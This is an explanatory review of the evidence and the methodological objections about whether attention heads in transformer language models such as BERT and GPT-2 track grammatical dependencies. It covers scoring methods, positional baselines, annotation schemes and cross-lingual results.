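# Do Attention Heads in Transformers Compute Syntax? The Evidence and the Methodological Objections

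## Attention heads, grammatical relations and the claim in dispute

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every current large language model. An attention head is a small, repeated component of the network that carries information from one word to another. In the late 2010s researchers began to report that some heads' attention patterns match grammatical relations. When the network processes the object of a verb, for example, a particular head may put most of its weight on that verb, although nobody trained the network on grammatical labels. Many took this as evidence that language models compute syntax (the structure that ties the words of a sentence together) and do so inside those heads. Others suspect that the finding depends heavily on how researchers measured it. The two sides mostly accept the same measurements but disagree about what follows from them.

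### What an attention head computes

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called a vector. It then revises the vector layer by layer, which matters because a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but the vector for "it" starts out identical in both, so the model has to add information about the chicken or the road.

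Attention heads do that job. Each layer has several of them working side by side; the smaller of the two original versions of BERT, the model at the centre of this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 in all. Every head has its own learned matrices, and with them it makes three new vectors from the current vector of each word *i*: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the query of the word under revision with the keys of the other words:

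$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

The dot product of query and key gives a score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores in a manageable range. Exponentiating the scaled scores and dividing each result by their total gives the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. If three words have scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

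Then comes a separate calculation, in which the head uses the weights to mix the value vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Another learned matrix transforms this sum, and the network adds the result to the running vector of word *i*, along with the results from the other heads in the layer.

Queries and keys determine how much weight each word gets, while the values, which come from a different matrix, determine what information is passed on. An attention map, in which darker lines join more strongly linked words, shows only the weights. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that, of the three words above, the top word has a value vector of length 0.1 and the runner-up has one of length 5. The top word, with 84% of the weight, then contributes a vector of length 0.08 to the output, while the runner-up, with 11%, contributes one of length 0.57, almost seven times as long. Ferrando,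 Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, accordingly treat the query-key and value-output parts of a head as distinct units.

### Grammatical relations and how to score them

The grammar in this debate is nearly always dependency grammar, which describes a sentence as a set of links between pairs of words. De Marneffe and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Dependencies*, the account of a widely used annotation scheme, define a dependency as "a binary asymmetrical relation". It joins two words, and one of them, the dependent, attaches to the other, the parent word. (Linguists call the parent word the head, which has nothing to do with attention heads.) Each word has exactly one parent word, apart from a single root. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the textbook, parse "Book me the flight through Houston" as follows:

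| Word | Parent word | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Book | none | root |
| me | Book | indirect object |
| the | flight | determiner |
| flight | Book | direct object |
| through | Houston | case marker (here a preposition) |
| Houston | flight | nominal modifier |

Researchers grade a parser by counting how many words it attaches to the correct parent word. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a parser wrongly makes "me" the subject of "flight", and correctly attaches "flight" to "Book" but mislabels the link. Four of the six words have the right parent and the right label. Five have the right parent, so the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), which ignores labels, is 5/6. A looser version, UUAS, also ignores which word in the link is the parent.

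An attention head produces weights rather than a parse, so researchers have to convert the weights into predictions. For each word, they usually take the other word that receives the most weight as the head's prediction. The overall attachment score is then a harsh test for a head that specializes in one relation. A head that found every direct object and nothing else would get one word right in the sentence about Houston, a score of 1/6. Most studies therefore grade heads on each relation separately, measuring how often a given head finds the verb for a direct object, or the noun for a determiner.

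English complicates the question because its grammatical relations are closely tied to word order. "The" comes shortly before its noun, and an object usually comes soon after its verb. Jurafsky and Martin stress that position does not determine the relation. But position is still informative, and a head with no sensitivity to grammar can use it to find some related words.

### Models that read both ways and models that look back

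BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder. It is trained largely to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, and any word can attend to any other. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a decoder, as are the models behind today's chatbots. A decoder predicts the next word from the words so far, so each word can attend only to itself and earlier words.

In BERT, "Book" and "flight" can each attend to the other. In GPT-2, a word cannot attend to later words. "Flight" can attend back to its parent, "Book", but "the" cannot attend forward to its parent, "flight", so any trace of that relation has to appear as "flight" attending to "the". Researchers get around this by counting a link in either direction. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of BERT's training, took the larger of the two weights between each pair of words. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language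 Learning* (2026) applied the same rule to GPT-2-type models, where only one of the two weights can be above zero.

Timing is also a problem. In another of the textbook's sentences, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a decoder predicts "are" or "is" when the last word it has processed is "cabinet". A head that links "are" back to "keys" works one position too late to help with that prediction, though it may well help with something later in the sentence. Its attention map would look like clear evidence of subject-verb agreement even though the head had no part in producing the correct verb.

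Most of the evidence comes from encoders, which process text in both directions. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that 59% studied only encoders, 28% only decoders, and 13% both. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the individual results. It is unclear how far the encoder results apply to the decoders that people now use.

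### Three claims that tend to run together

"This head tracks direct objects" can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is **correspondence**, which means that the head's strongest attention joins words in a given relation more often than a stated baseline does. Checking it requires only attention maps and a parsed corpus.

**Specificity** is the claim that the match depends on the grammatical relation itself. A head specific to direct objects should still attend from the object to its verb when more words separate them, and it should not attend from a noun to a verb that often occurs with it but has no grammatical link to it in the sentence.

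**Causal use** is the claim that the model relies on the head to handle grammar. If it does, switching the head off or altering its output should predictably change how the model handles grammatical objects.

Vig and Belinkov (2019) give a clear example of correspondence without specificity in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through the smallest GPT-2 model and computed the share of each head's attention that fell on pairs of words in a dependency relation. They also measured how much each head's weights varied between texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and expected heads that attend by fixed position to match dependency relations poorly. The head with the highest share, 0.42, was also the least variable, at 0.004. It attends to the previous word, whatever that word is. In that corpus a word has a 42% chance of standing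 in a dependency relation with its neighbour, so a rule that always picks the previous word would get the same score without using any grammatical information.

A model could still use a previous-word head in some grammatical computation, and a head can have a causal role without an attention map that resembles a parse. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a study of translation in three multilingual models, selected heads only by their effects. Using activation patching, it copied the internal state of one head at a time from one run of a model into another and measured how the next-word probabilities changed. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, the selected heads pushed the output towards the copied sentence structure up to three to five times as strongly as the average head did. In mGPT the ratio stayed below two, which suggests a more distributed mechanism. The same heads also pushed the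 output weakly towards the language of the copied run, so the label "syntax" does not fit them perfectly.

Causal use matters most for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. People rely on a component's label when they predict the model's behaviour or try to change it, so a plausible label is useful only if it describes what the component does, and a wrong one may be worse than no label.

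### The standard case and where the objections bite

The argument from attention maps to syntax is seldom set out in full. A reasonable reconstruction goes like this:

The first premise is that, for some grammatical relations, at least one head attends most strongly to the right word far more often than a simple baseline picks it.

The second premise is that neither the distance between the words nor how often they occur together explains the match, so the head is responding to the relation.

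Premise 3: The weight that a head gives to a word measures how much that word influences the model's further computation.

Conclusion: The model uses the head to handle grammar.

The argument moves from correspondence (Premise 1) to specificity (Premise 2), and Premise 3 is supposed to extend it to causal use. Its best-known source is *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), in which Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues report a BERT head that picks the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance rule. They wrote that an attention weight "has a clear meaning", namely how much a word counts in computing another's next representation, and suggested that this kind of attention may be one reason for BERT's success. They were more careful than some who cite them, and did not claim that individual heads capture dependency structure as a whole. A shorter version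 of the argument still appears in *Derivational Probing* (2025), which cites the alignment between heads and relations as evidence that transformers capture those relations in their attention weights.

The objection about thresholds and other analyst's choices challenges Premise 1. Whether a head succeeds "more often than a baseline" depends on the baseline, the margin required to label the head, and what counts as a hit. Researchers typically search all the heads and report the best one for each relation, so a high score may be partly due to chance. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, counted a head as right if the correct word was among its top three, because the top weight often lands on punctuation or on the marker that separates passages. Other studies drop the special markers altogether. Rogers, Kovaleva and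 Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of research on BERT, doubt that conclusions drawn from the remaining weights are warranted if the markers matter to the model. These choices are all reasonable, but they affect the scores, and the survey found that two of the main studies agreed on direct objects while their evidence on subjects, adverbs and adjectives varied.

Premise 2 has two rival explanations. The first is position, as in the GPT-2 head above, which remains a concern in newer models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes, which are procedures meant to extract linguistic information from a model's internal states, and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the distance between the related words. Those probes were not attention heads, so the result bears on heads only indirectly. The second is how often words occur together. A head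 might link "raise" and "capital" because they are a frequent pair, and it would be credited with finding a direct object whenever "capital" happens to be the object of "raise". Ma and colleagues reported that many of the heads that ranked highly under the usual methods highlight frequent word pairs whether or not the words are grammatically related.

The two-step structure of an attention head is a problem for Premise 3. Ferrando and colleagues point out that looking only at the weights ignores the size of the vectors they multiply. Rogers and colleagues add that later transformations in the network come between any one head's pattern and the model's output. They also quote a warning from earlier work on probes that applies here too: "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used." *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found this gap between presence and use in practice. How easily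 probes recovered syntax from a model did not explain how well that model did on targeted tests of grammar.

Someone could accept all three premises and still object to the word "head" in the conclusion. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examined small transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several independent processes ran at once, so the researchers knew exactly what the network had to compute. The attention heads need not divide the work by process, because the task constrained only their combined contribution. If language models behave similarly, a model could perform a grammatical computation that no single head performs.

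There is much less evidence on the later steps than on the first. Graichen and colleagues classed 81% of the methods in their review as purely observational, and only 19% of the studies intervened on a model to see what changed. Observation can establish correspondence and, with good controls, make specificity plausible, but showing causal use requires an intervention.

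## Reading grammatical relations off attention weights

Most of the observational evidence about attention heads comes from finding the word that each word attends to most and checking the pair against a parsed corpus. Clark and colleagues described this procedure for BERT in 2019, and later studies changed only the details. The procedure doesn't involve training a classifier, so there is no risk that a classifier has learned the grammar itself.

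### The procedure on a five-word sentence

In "The dog buried a femur", BERT might split the rare last word into "fem" and "ur". BERT also adds a marker at each end of the text, so it would see eight tokens, and every head would produce an eight-by-eight grid of weights. The parsed corpus has only five words for this sentence, so the grid has to shrink to five by five.

Researchers add up the weights on a split word's pieces to get the attention *to* that word. If "buried" gives 0.15 to "fem" and 0.10 to "ur", it gives 0.25 to "femur". They average the weights from the pieces to get the attention *from* that word. If "fem" gives "buried" 0.80 and "ur" gives it 0.60, then "femur" gives it 0.70. Each word's weights still add up to 1. About 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data needed this conversion.

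Here is the result for one head, with invented weights. Each row shows where one word's attention goes.

| From | The | dog | buried | a | femur | Markers | Prediction | Correct parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.55 | dog | dog |
| dog | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.70 | The | buried |
| buried | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | femur | none (root) |
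| a | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | buried | femur |
| femur | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | buried | buried |

The head's prediction for each word is the largest weight in that word's row, excluding the weights on the markers and on the word itself. This head gets the direct object right ("femur" to "buried") and one of the two determiners, but misses the subject. Over the whole sentence it gets two words out of five, with "buried" counted as wrong because the head has no way to mark it as the root.

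Clark and colleagues did this for all 144 heads of the smaller version of BERT, using Wall Street Journal text annotated for grammar, and kept the best head for each relation. They also tried the opposite direction, in which the parent word picks its dependent. In the table, "buried" picks "femur", which is right for the object relation but wrong for the subject relation, where the correct answer is "dog". The dependent-to-parent direction worked better for all but one of the relations they list, probably because a verb can have several dependents but only one top choice.

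The scoring counts every prediction equally, whether it rests on an attention weight of 0.12, as for "dog", or 0.70, as for "femur". It also doesn't penalize false positives. The direct-object score covers only words that are direct objects, so a head that attended from every noun to the nearest verb, even when the noun was a subject, could score very well. A high score is therefore evidence that a head's attention matches a relation, but not that it is specific to that relation.

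The large share of attention that the markers receive in the table is realistic. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to the marker that separates passages. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to this separator when the head's function does not apply. In their best direct-object head, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. If the markers are dropped, these words are given a prediction anyway, though Clark and colleagues report that dropping them makes little difference to the accuracy of most heads. GPT-2 shows a similar pattern. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of its attention goes to the first token of the sentence, and over 97% in some heads, and they excluded that attention from their analysis.

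### The change for decoders

If the table came from a decoder such as GPT-2, every weight above the diagonal would be zero, and "The" could never pick out "dog". Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, adapted the procedure for GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open decoder models. They too count links in either direction, so that the prediction for word *i* is

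$$\arg\max_{j \neq i} \; \max(\alpha_{ij}, \alpha_{ji})$$

If we keep only the lower half of the table, "The" receives 0.12 from "dog" and less from every other word, so the prediction for "The" is again "dog".

The rule loses the direction of the link. The weight of 0.70 between "femur" and "buried" makes each word the prediction for the other. The rule also compares weights on different scales, because a word early in a text divides its attention among a few predecessors, while a late word may divide it among a thousand. Aoyama and Wilcox calculate that if attention were spread evenly in a context of 1,024 tokens, the tenth word would give about 0.1 to each earlier word but receive only about 0.002 from the average later one. They tried rescaling the weights to correct for this, got similar results, and kept the raw weights.

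A whole model's score is the average accuracy of the best head for each relation, with common relations given more weight. This score can never be lower than that of the best single head, and it is generous because the scorer must know a word's relation in advance to choose which head to use. Using the same two-way rule, *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* found heads in GPT-2-type models that specialize in function words such as determiners and prepositions.

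Vig and Belinkov measured the share of attention that falls on grammatically related pairs of words, which doesn't require identifying the word that receives the most attention. In GPT-2, this share was highest in the middle layers. Determiners and auxiliaries received more attention in the lower layers, and subjects received more in the deeper ones. The measure counts weak attention as well as strong, but it can't show whether a head would attend most to the right word in a given sentence.

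### What single heads find

These are some of Clark and colleagues' results for BERT. The last column gives the positional baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the word at the fixed distance that works best for that relation.

| Relation | Best head (layer, number) | Accuracy (%) | Positional baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 8, 10 | 86.8 | 40.0 (two words to the left) |
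| Determiner | 8, 11 | 94.3 | 51.7 (next word) |
| Subject | 8, 2 | 58.5 | 45.5 (next word) |
| Noun compound | 4, 10 | 70.4 | 70.2 (next word) |
| All relations | 7, 6 | 34.5 | 26.3 (next word) |

The results for objects and determiners are hard to dismiss, even though a single fixed distance may be too weak a baseline. The result for objects of prepositions is similar, at 76.3% against the baseline's 34.6%. The subject result is much less impressive, which is awkward because subject-verb agreement is the standard test of whether a language model handles syntax. For noun compounds such as "stock market", the best of 144 heads does no better than a rule that always picks the next word.

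The head that scores best on noun compounds also scores best on adjectives, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries (the "was" in "was eaten"). In English, all four usually come before their parent word, so a head that attends from a word to a parent later in the sentence could score best on each of them. This head beats the next-word rule by 0.2 points on noun compounds, 7.3 on adjectives, 9.6 on auxiliaries and 42.0 on passive auxiliaries. Calling it a "noun compound head" would be misleading, and "auxiliary head" would be too narrow. Listing the best head for each relation hides this kind of overlap, because each row of the results appears to describe a different head.

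Clark and colleagues ran the same test on coreference, the link between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the company" and "it". They checked how often the main word of an expression attends most to the main word of an earlier expression with the same referent. One head did this 65% of the time. Picking the nearest earlier expression gives 27%, matching the main words gives 52%, and a simple rule-based system, which tries several kinds of match in turn, gives 69%. Coreference is more a matter of meaning than of syntax, but its links are usually longer than grammatical ones, and the nearest-expression rule does badly on them. Proximity therefore cannot explain what at least one head does, though matching words and their near-synonyms might explain a good part of it.

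Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the test on the larger version of BERT, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and on RoBERTa, which has the same design but more training. They used a different corpus, the 1,000 English sentences of the Parallel Universal Dependencies treebank, and ignored the direction of the links. The best BERT head found 86.4% of objects against a positional baseline of 40.5%, and 60.7% of subjects against 40.4%. For adjectives and adverbs, the lead over the baseline was only about five points. A BERT with random weights found 12.9% of objects, so the pattern comes from training, not from the architecture.

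The result for objects is very close to that of Clark and colleagues, despite the different corpus, annotation and model size. But the scores vary more across models. RoBERTa is stronger than BERT on most language tasks, yet its best head found only 69.3% of objects and 74.4% of determiners, compared with 96.3% of determiners for BERT. Even a BERT that distinguishes capital letters scored nine points lower on objects than one that doesn't. If these heads were the main source of a model's grammatical ability, we would expect the better model to have better heads. RoBERTa may spread this computation over more heads, or do it in a way that the largest attention weight doesn't reveal.

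Htut and colleagues then tested BERT after further training. Training it to judge whether sentences are grammatical hardly changed the scores. Oddly, training it on a task about meaning, judging whether one sentence follows from another, improved accuracy on some long-distance links. For clauses that act as subjects, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 63.0%.

### From single links to whole trees

The predictions in the five-word example don't form a parse, because "The" and "dog" point to each other, as do "buried" and "femur". To get a proper tree, researchers treat each attention weight as the strength of a possible link between two words. An algorithm then finds the maximum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the highest total weight that gives every word except the root exactly one parent and contains no loops.

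Suppose the algorithm is given "buried" as the root and uses each word's row of weights to choose its parent. It has to break the loop between "The" and "dog". Keeping "The" under "dog" and attaching "dog" to "buried" adds 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38 to the total. Keeping "dog" under "The" and attaching "The" to "buried" adds only 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. The algorithm takes the first option, so the subject now has the correct parent, even though "buried" didn't have the highest weight in the row for "dog". Three of the four words other than the root now have the right parent, up from two. The weights haven't changed, so the improvement comes from the rules for building a tree and from being given the root.

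This is why tree scores need a baseline with similar advantages. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained seven systems to translate English into other languages. They supplied the correct root and built trees from each of the 48 heads in each system's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. The best of the 336 heads reached an attachment score of 38.9%. Trees built from random weights reached 10.1%, but a right-branching tree, which links each word to the next, reached 35.1%. A parser trained on annotated sentences reached 88.2% on the same data. Raganato and Tiedemann found that their better trees also mostly linked each word to the next.

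Htut and colleagues got much the same result with BERT and RoBERTa. In most layers, the best head slightly outperformed the right-branching tree, though this time only the heads' trees were given the correct root. They concluded that some heads specialize in particular relations but no head parses whole sentences. RoBERTa, which had done worst on single links, did best on the four relations they scored from trees, so the ranking of two models can depend on how one converts attention weights into links.

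If different heads handle different relations, we would expect a tree built from one head to be poor. In *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) therefore averaged the weights of up to four heads for each relation and direction, chosen for their combined accuracy, and built one tree from all the averages. Trees built with a single head per relation and direction scored 37.4%, barely above the right-branching tree's 35.5%, while groups of four raised the score to 52.0%.

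This result gives little support to the idea that heads specialise by relation. Limisiewicz and colleagues also tried using the same four heads per direction for all relations, eight heads in total, and scored 51.2%. Selecting heads separately for each relation took 48 heads and added less than one point, though it did allow the method to label the links. Most of the gain came from averaging several heads, and hardly any from matching heads to relations.

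The groups of four also show how narrow a single head can be. One BERT head links an adjective to its noun when they are at most two positions apart, and another does so when they are farther apart, as in "a stable, green economy". Two heads divide the object relation in a similar way. So a head may handle only part of a grammatical relation, or several relations, like the head that performed best on four kinds of modifier.

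Finding these heads takes little annotation. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose heads on one set of sentences and scored them on another. Ten annotated sentences were enough to find heads that beat the positional baseline on average for relations other than those between clauses. This gives some reassurance that the best of 144 heads didn't score well just by luck.

### A weaker result for agreement

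Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, came to a less favourable result with a different measure. They generated sentences such as "the cat near the dogs does sleep", in which the verb agrees with "cat" and the other noun is a distractor. They then compared how much attention the verb gives to each noun, averaged over all the heads in a layer, and turned the subject's share into a "confusion score":

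$$-\log_2 \frac{\text{attention to the subject}}{\text{attention to the subject and the distractor}}$$

A score of 0 means all of this attention goes to the subject, and 1 means an even split. Averaged over BERT's layers, the scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, so the subject received roughly 57% down to 51% of the attention. This attention is a very weak guide to which noun controls the verb. The results were no better for reflexives. In "the lord could comfort the witch by himself", only "the lord" can be the antecedent of "himself", yet the score was 0.92.

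The small differences went in the expected direction. Confusion was lower when the distractor differed from the subject in number, when it was inside a relative clause ("the cat that can comfort the dogs"), and in the higher layers. Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that attention reflects syntax, though incompletely.

These scores can be consistent with the finding of specialist heads. Suppose that one of a layer's twelve heads attends only to the subject, the other eleven split their attention evenly between the two nouns, and every head gives the pair the same total weight. The subject's share is then 6.5 out of 12, or 54%, and the confusion score is 0.88. A layer could therefore contain a perfect subject head and still score close to chance. Lin and colleagues averaged over every head, while Clark and colleagues reported the best one, and neither method shows how much of a layer's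 output depends on the specialist. Still, even the best head found only 58.5% of subjects in ordinary text, so both studies give reason to doubt that attention weights reveal much about agreement.

### Whose grammar counts as correct

All the accuracy figures for relations and trees depend on an annotation scheme, and linguists disagree about how to draw the links. Clark and colleagues used Stanford Dependencies, an older scheme in which a preposition is the parent of its noun. In Universal Dependencies, which most later studies use, the noun is the parent, so "Houston" is the parent of "through" in the earlier example.

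This explains why the object of a preposition was the only relation in their list for which the parent (the preposition) attends to the dependent (its noun). Universal Dependencies treats the noun as the parent, so the same behaviour becomes a dependent attending to its parent, as in the other relations. Limisiewicz and colleagues, who used Universal Dependencies, indeed found that a single head did better from preposition to noun (83.0%) than from noun to preposition (67.1%).

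Possessives are a harder case. In "the dog's bone", the annotation makes "dog" the dependent of "bone", but the best BERT head for this relation attends from "'s" to "bone" instead. Clark and colleagues counted that as correct in their 80.5% for possessives. They treat it as a harmless difference of convention and a sign that BERT didn't learn by copying a human scheme. Lin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on BERT's vectors to find the subject of a sentence, and the classifiers did badly on sentences such as "the queen's bee can sting". They guess that BERT sometimes confuses the possessive "'s" with the "'s" of "she's sleeping", which would make "queen" look like a subject. If that is right, some of the disagreement with the annotation would be error rather than convention, but they did not test the guess on attention heads.

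Limisiewicz and colleagues went furthest and changed the annotation to suit BERT. They made three modifications after looking at its attention patterns:

- In "cat is an animal", Universal Dependencies makes "animal" the root and attaches "is" to it. They made "is" the root.
- In "there is a spoon", they counted "there" as a subject.
- In "apples, oranges and pears", they attached each item to the one before it, where the original scheme attaches them all to the first.

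With these changes, a group of four heads found the subject from the verb in 76.0% of cases, compared with 70.1% without them. Adjusting the annotation after seeing the results is circular, and a critic could fairly say that enough adjustments would make any pattern look grammatical. But the changes are few, and two of them resemble Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, a scheme that linguists designed for their own reasons. The tree scores also still use the original annotation. The six-point gain is too small to rescue a failed result or create a strong one, but it is nearly half the 13-point lead that Clark and colleagues reported for subjects, so a small lead over a baseline may depend on the choice of annotation.

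### How far the finding travels

Tests in other languages can separate grammar from position better than tests in English. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested multilingual BERT, a version trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, on translations of the same 1,000 sentences into 18 languages. For every head, they multiplied each weight by the weight in the opposite direction and built a maximum spanning tree from the results. They ignored the direction of the links when scoring the trees, and compared them with a baseline that joined each pair of neighbouring words.

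The best head beat the baseline in all 18 languages, but the margin varied a lot. In Czech it was 53% against 40%, in English 47% against 36%, and in Korean 64% against 55%. In French, Italian and Chinese, the best of 144 heads was only one point ahead. Ravishankar and colleagues suspect that the small margin in Chinese is partly due to BERT splitting the text into single characters, but they found nothing that distinguished French and Italian from the other languages. The same head, number 8 in layer 10, gave the best tree in seven of the languages.

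The results for individual relations make a stronger case. In Hindi the verb comes last and the subject may be far from it, with the object in between, so the best fixed-distance rule finds only 10% of subjects, compared with 39% in English. Yet the same head, head 9 in layer 3, found 60% of subjects in English and 52% in Hindi, which a purely positional head could not do. For objects, however, different heads did best in different languages.

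Ravishankar and colleagues also trained the model to parse, then read trees off its attention again. The best English head went from 47% to 71%, and several other languages gained more than 20 points. So attention weights can hold most of a parse tree when the model is trained to parse, and the earlier low scores were not due to a limit on what the weights can represent. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because they fine-tuned the model on the treebanks they used for scoring. French, however, rose only from 41% to 45%, and Japanese fell from 45% to 42%.

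Limisiewicz and colleagues had earlier tested their groups of heads on nine languages. Average accuracy on relations other than those between clauses was 71.4% in the five languages with subject-verb-object order and 56.7% in Turkish, Korean and Japanese, which put the verb last. In Korean the heads did worse than the positional baseline, at 32.4% against 41.8%. The researchers suggest that the model saw too little text in these languages. Annotation may be another reason, because a head chosen for one set of conventions will do badly on another. They chose the Korean heads on one treebank and scored them on another, and Ravishankar and colleagues excluded Korean from one of their own comparisons because its treebanks differ in annotation.

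In a systematic review of the wider literature, Graichen and colleagues collected 3,074 results from work up to July 2025. Of the 140 papers that looked at internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear support for syntactic knowledge in the model. That figure relies on the papers' own assessments of their results, and positive findings are more likely to be published. It also pools more than 80 methods, of which reading attention weights is only one. When the reviewers tried to break the papers down by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and too mixed to compare.

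Much of that work also overlaps. BERT accounts for 30% of all the results, and 69% of the articles deal only with English. Repeated findings of object heads in English BERT make it very likely that the model has them, but add much less to what we know about Llama or about Turkish. More attention maps also cannot show what function the heads serve.

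## Word position, baselines and thresholds

The best BERT head for direct objects finds the verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a fixed-distance baseline. The case for syntax heads rests on gaps like this one, so we need to know how strong the baseline is, how large a gap should be before we call a head "syntactic", and how many heads were tested to find the best one.

### Related words are usually close together

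Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured the distance between related words in the Wall Street Journal treebank. Nine in ten adjectives are within two words of their noun, and the same is true of auxiliaries and their verbs. The distance that covers nine in ten cases is three words for determiners, four for direct objects and seven for subjects. Links between clauses are much longer, and the equivalent distance for adverbial clauses is 17 words.

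Vig and Belinkov found an average distance of 3.89 tokens in their Wikipedia sentences. Averages like this overstate the typical distance. Vigneaux and colleagues note that the median for a relation is generally below the mean, because a few long links pull the mean up.

*Physics of Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-type models trained on artificial languages, the attention between two positions depends strongly on the distance between them, and different heads attend most strongly at different distances. If grammatical links also have typical distances, some heads will match some relations by accident. A head that always attends one word back will link nearly every particle to its verb ("give up") and nearly every possessive "'s" to its noun, even if it has no information about grammar.

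### What a single distance misses

The positional baseline is meant to rule this out. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot et al. (2019) always guessed the word at the most common distance for each relation. Htut et al. and Limisiewicz et al. adopted this baseline, and Clark et al. used nearly the same one.

The trouble is that a rule with only one distance is very easy to beat. Take 100 invented direct objects:

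- 25 are pronouns, which all come right after the verb ("saw him").
- 15 are nouns that come right after the verb ("saw dogs").
- 40 are nouns two words after the verb ("saw the dog").
- 20 are nouns further away ("saw the old dog").

Always guessing the word one back gets 40 right, and so does always guessing the word two back. Guessing one back for pronouns and two back for nouns gets 65 right. Guessing the nearest verb to the left would get nearly all of them right.

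The nearest-verb rule doesn't distinguish direct objects from other nouns, so it would also link "postman" to "barked" in "barked at the postman". Yet it would beat the single-distance baseline by more than BERT's best object head does. A large lead over that baseline shows that a head isn't attending by fixed distance, but the head could still be relying on word class and nearness. Clark and colleagues used a nearest-candidate baseline for coreference, but all four studies used only single-distance baselines for grammatical relations.

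Telling verbs from nouns is part of syntax, but a much smaller part than identifying objects.

### Taking distance out of the comparison

*Physics of Language Models* used a stricter control. For each head, it subtracted the average attention at a given distance from the attention in the particular sentence:

$$B_{ij} = A_{ij} - \bar{A}_{i-j}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that word *i* gives to word *j*, and $\bar{A}_{i-j}$ is the head's average weight at distance $i-j$. If a head gives the word two positions back an average weight of 0.40, but gives it 0.70 in one sentence, only the extra 0.30 counts.

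After the subtraction, the remaining attention was still strongly concentrated on words that end a phrase and dropped off quickly on either side. A preference for certain distances can't produce that pattern, because the subtraction removes the head's whole distance profile. For English the control may be too strict, because determiners so often come right before their noun that subtracting the average would also remove part of what a genuine determiner head does. The result concerns phrase boundaries in artificial languages, so it shows that attention can follow structure beyond position, but not that any head in BERT does.

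Another approach is to move the words apart. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, on nouns whose meaning depends on a modifier, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smaller model, head 2 of layer 3 gave the modifier an average attention weight of 0.76. But the modifier always came right before the noun, so this could have been a previous-word head.

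Rivière and Trott first subtracted each head's general attention to the previous word, and head 2 still showed extra attention to the modifier. Then they inserted phrases such as "sort of" between the two words, and head 2 attended mainly to "of". Head 2 was therefore largely positional, though the subtraction had not shown this. Head 1 of the same layer no longer passed the subtraction check by the end of training, but it kept attending to the modifier across the inserted words. In the larger model, 11 of the 384 heads passed the subtraction check after correction for the number of heads and training stages tested. Several heads passed the insertion check, and at least one passed both.

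The insertion changes the grammar. In "friendly sort of lamb", a standard dependency parse attaches "friendly" to "sort", not to "lamb". A head that still attends from "lamb" to "friendly" is following something about meaning, not syntax, but it would pass the insertion check.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* avoided this problem by adding adverbs, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", which leaves the link between subject and verb intact. At a distance of three words, its probes were already 40 percentage points less accurate on that link. Overall, the probes still did far better than a baseline that used only distance, so distance doesn't fully explain their success. Running the same sentences through BERT's subject heads would be an easy and informative test.

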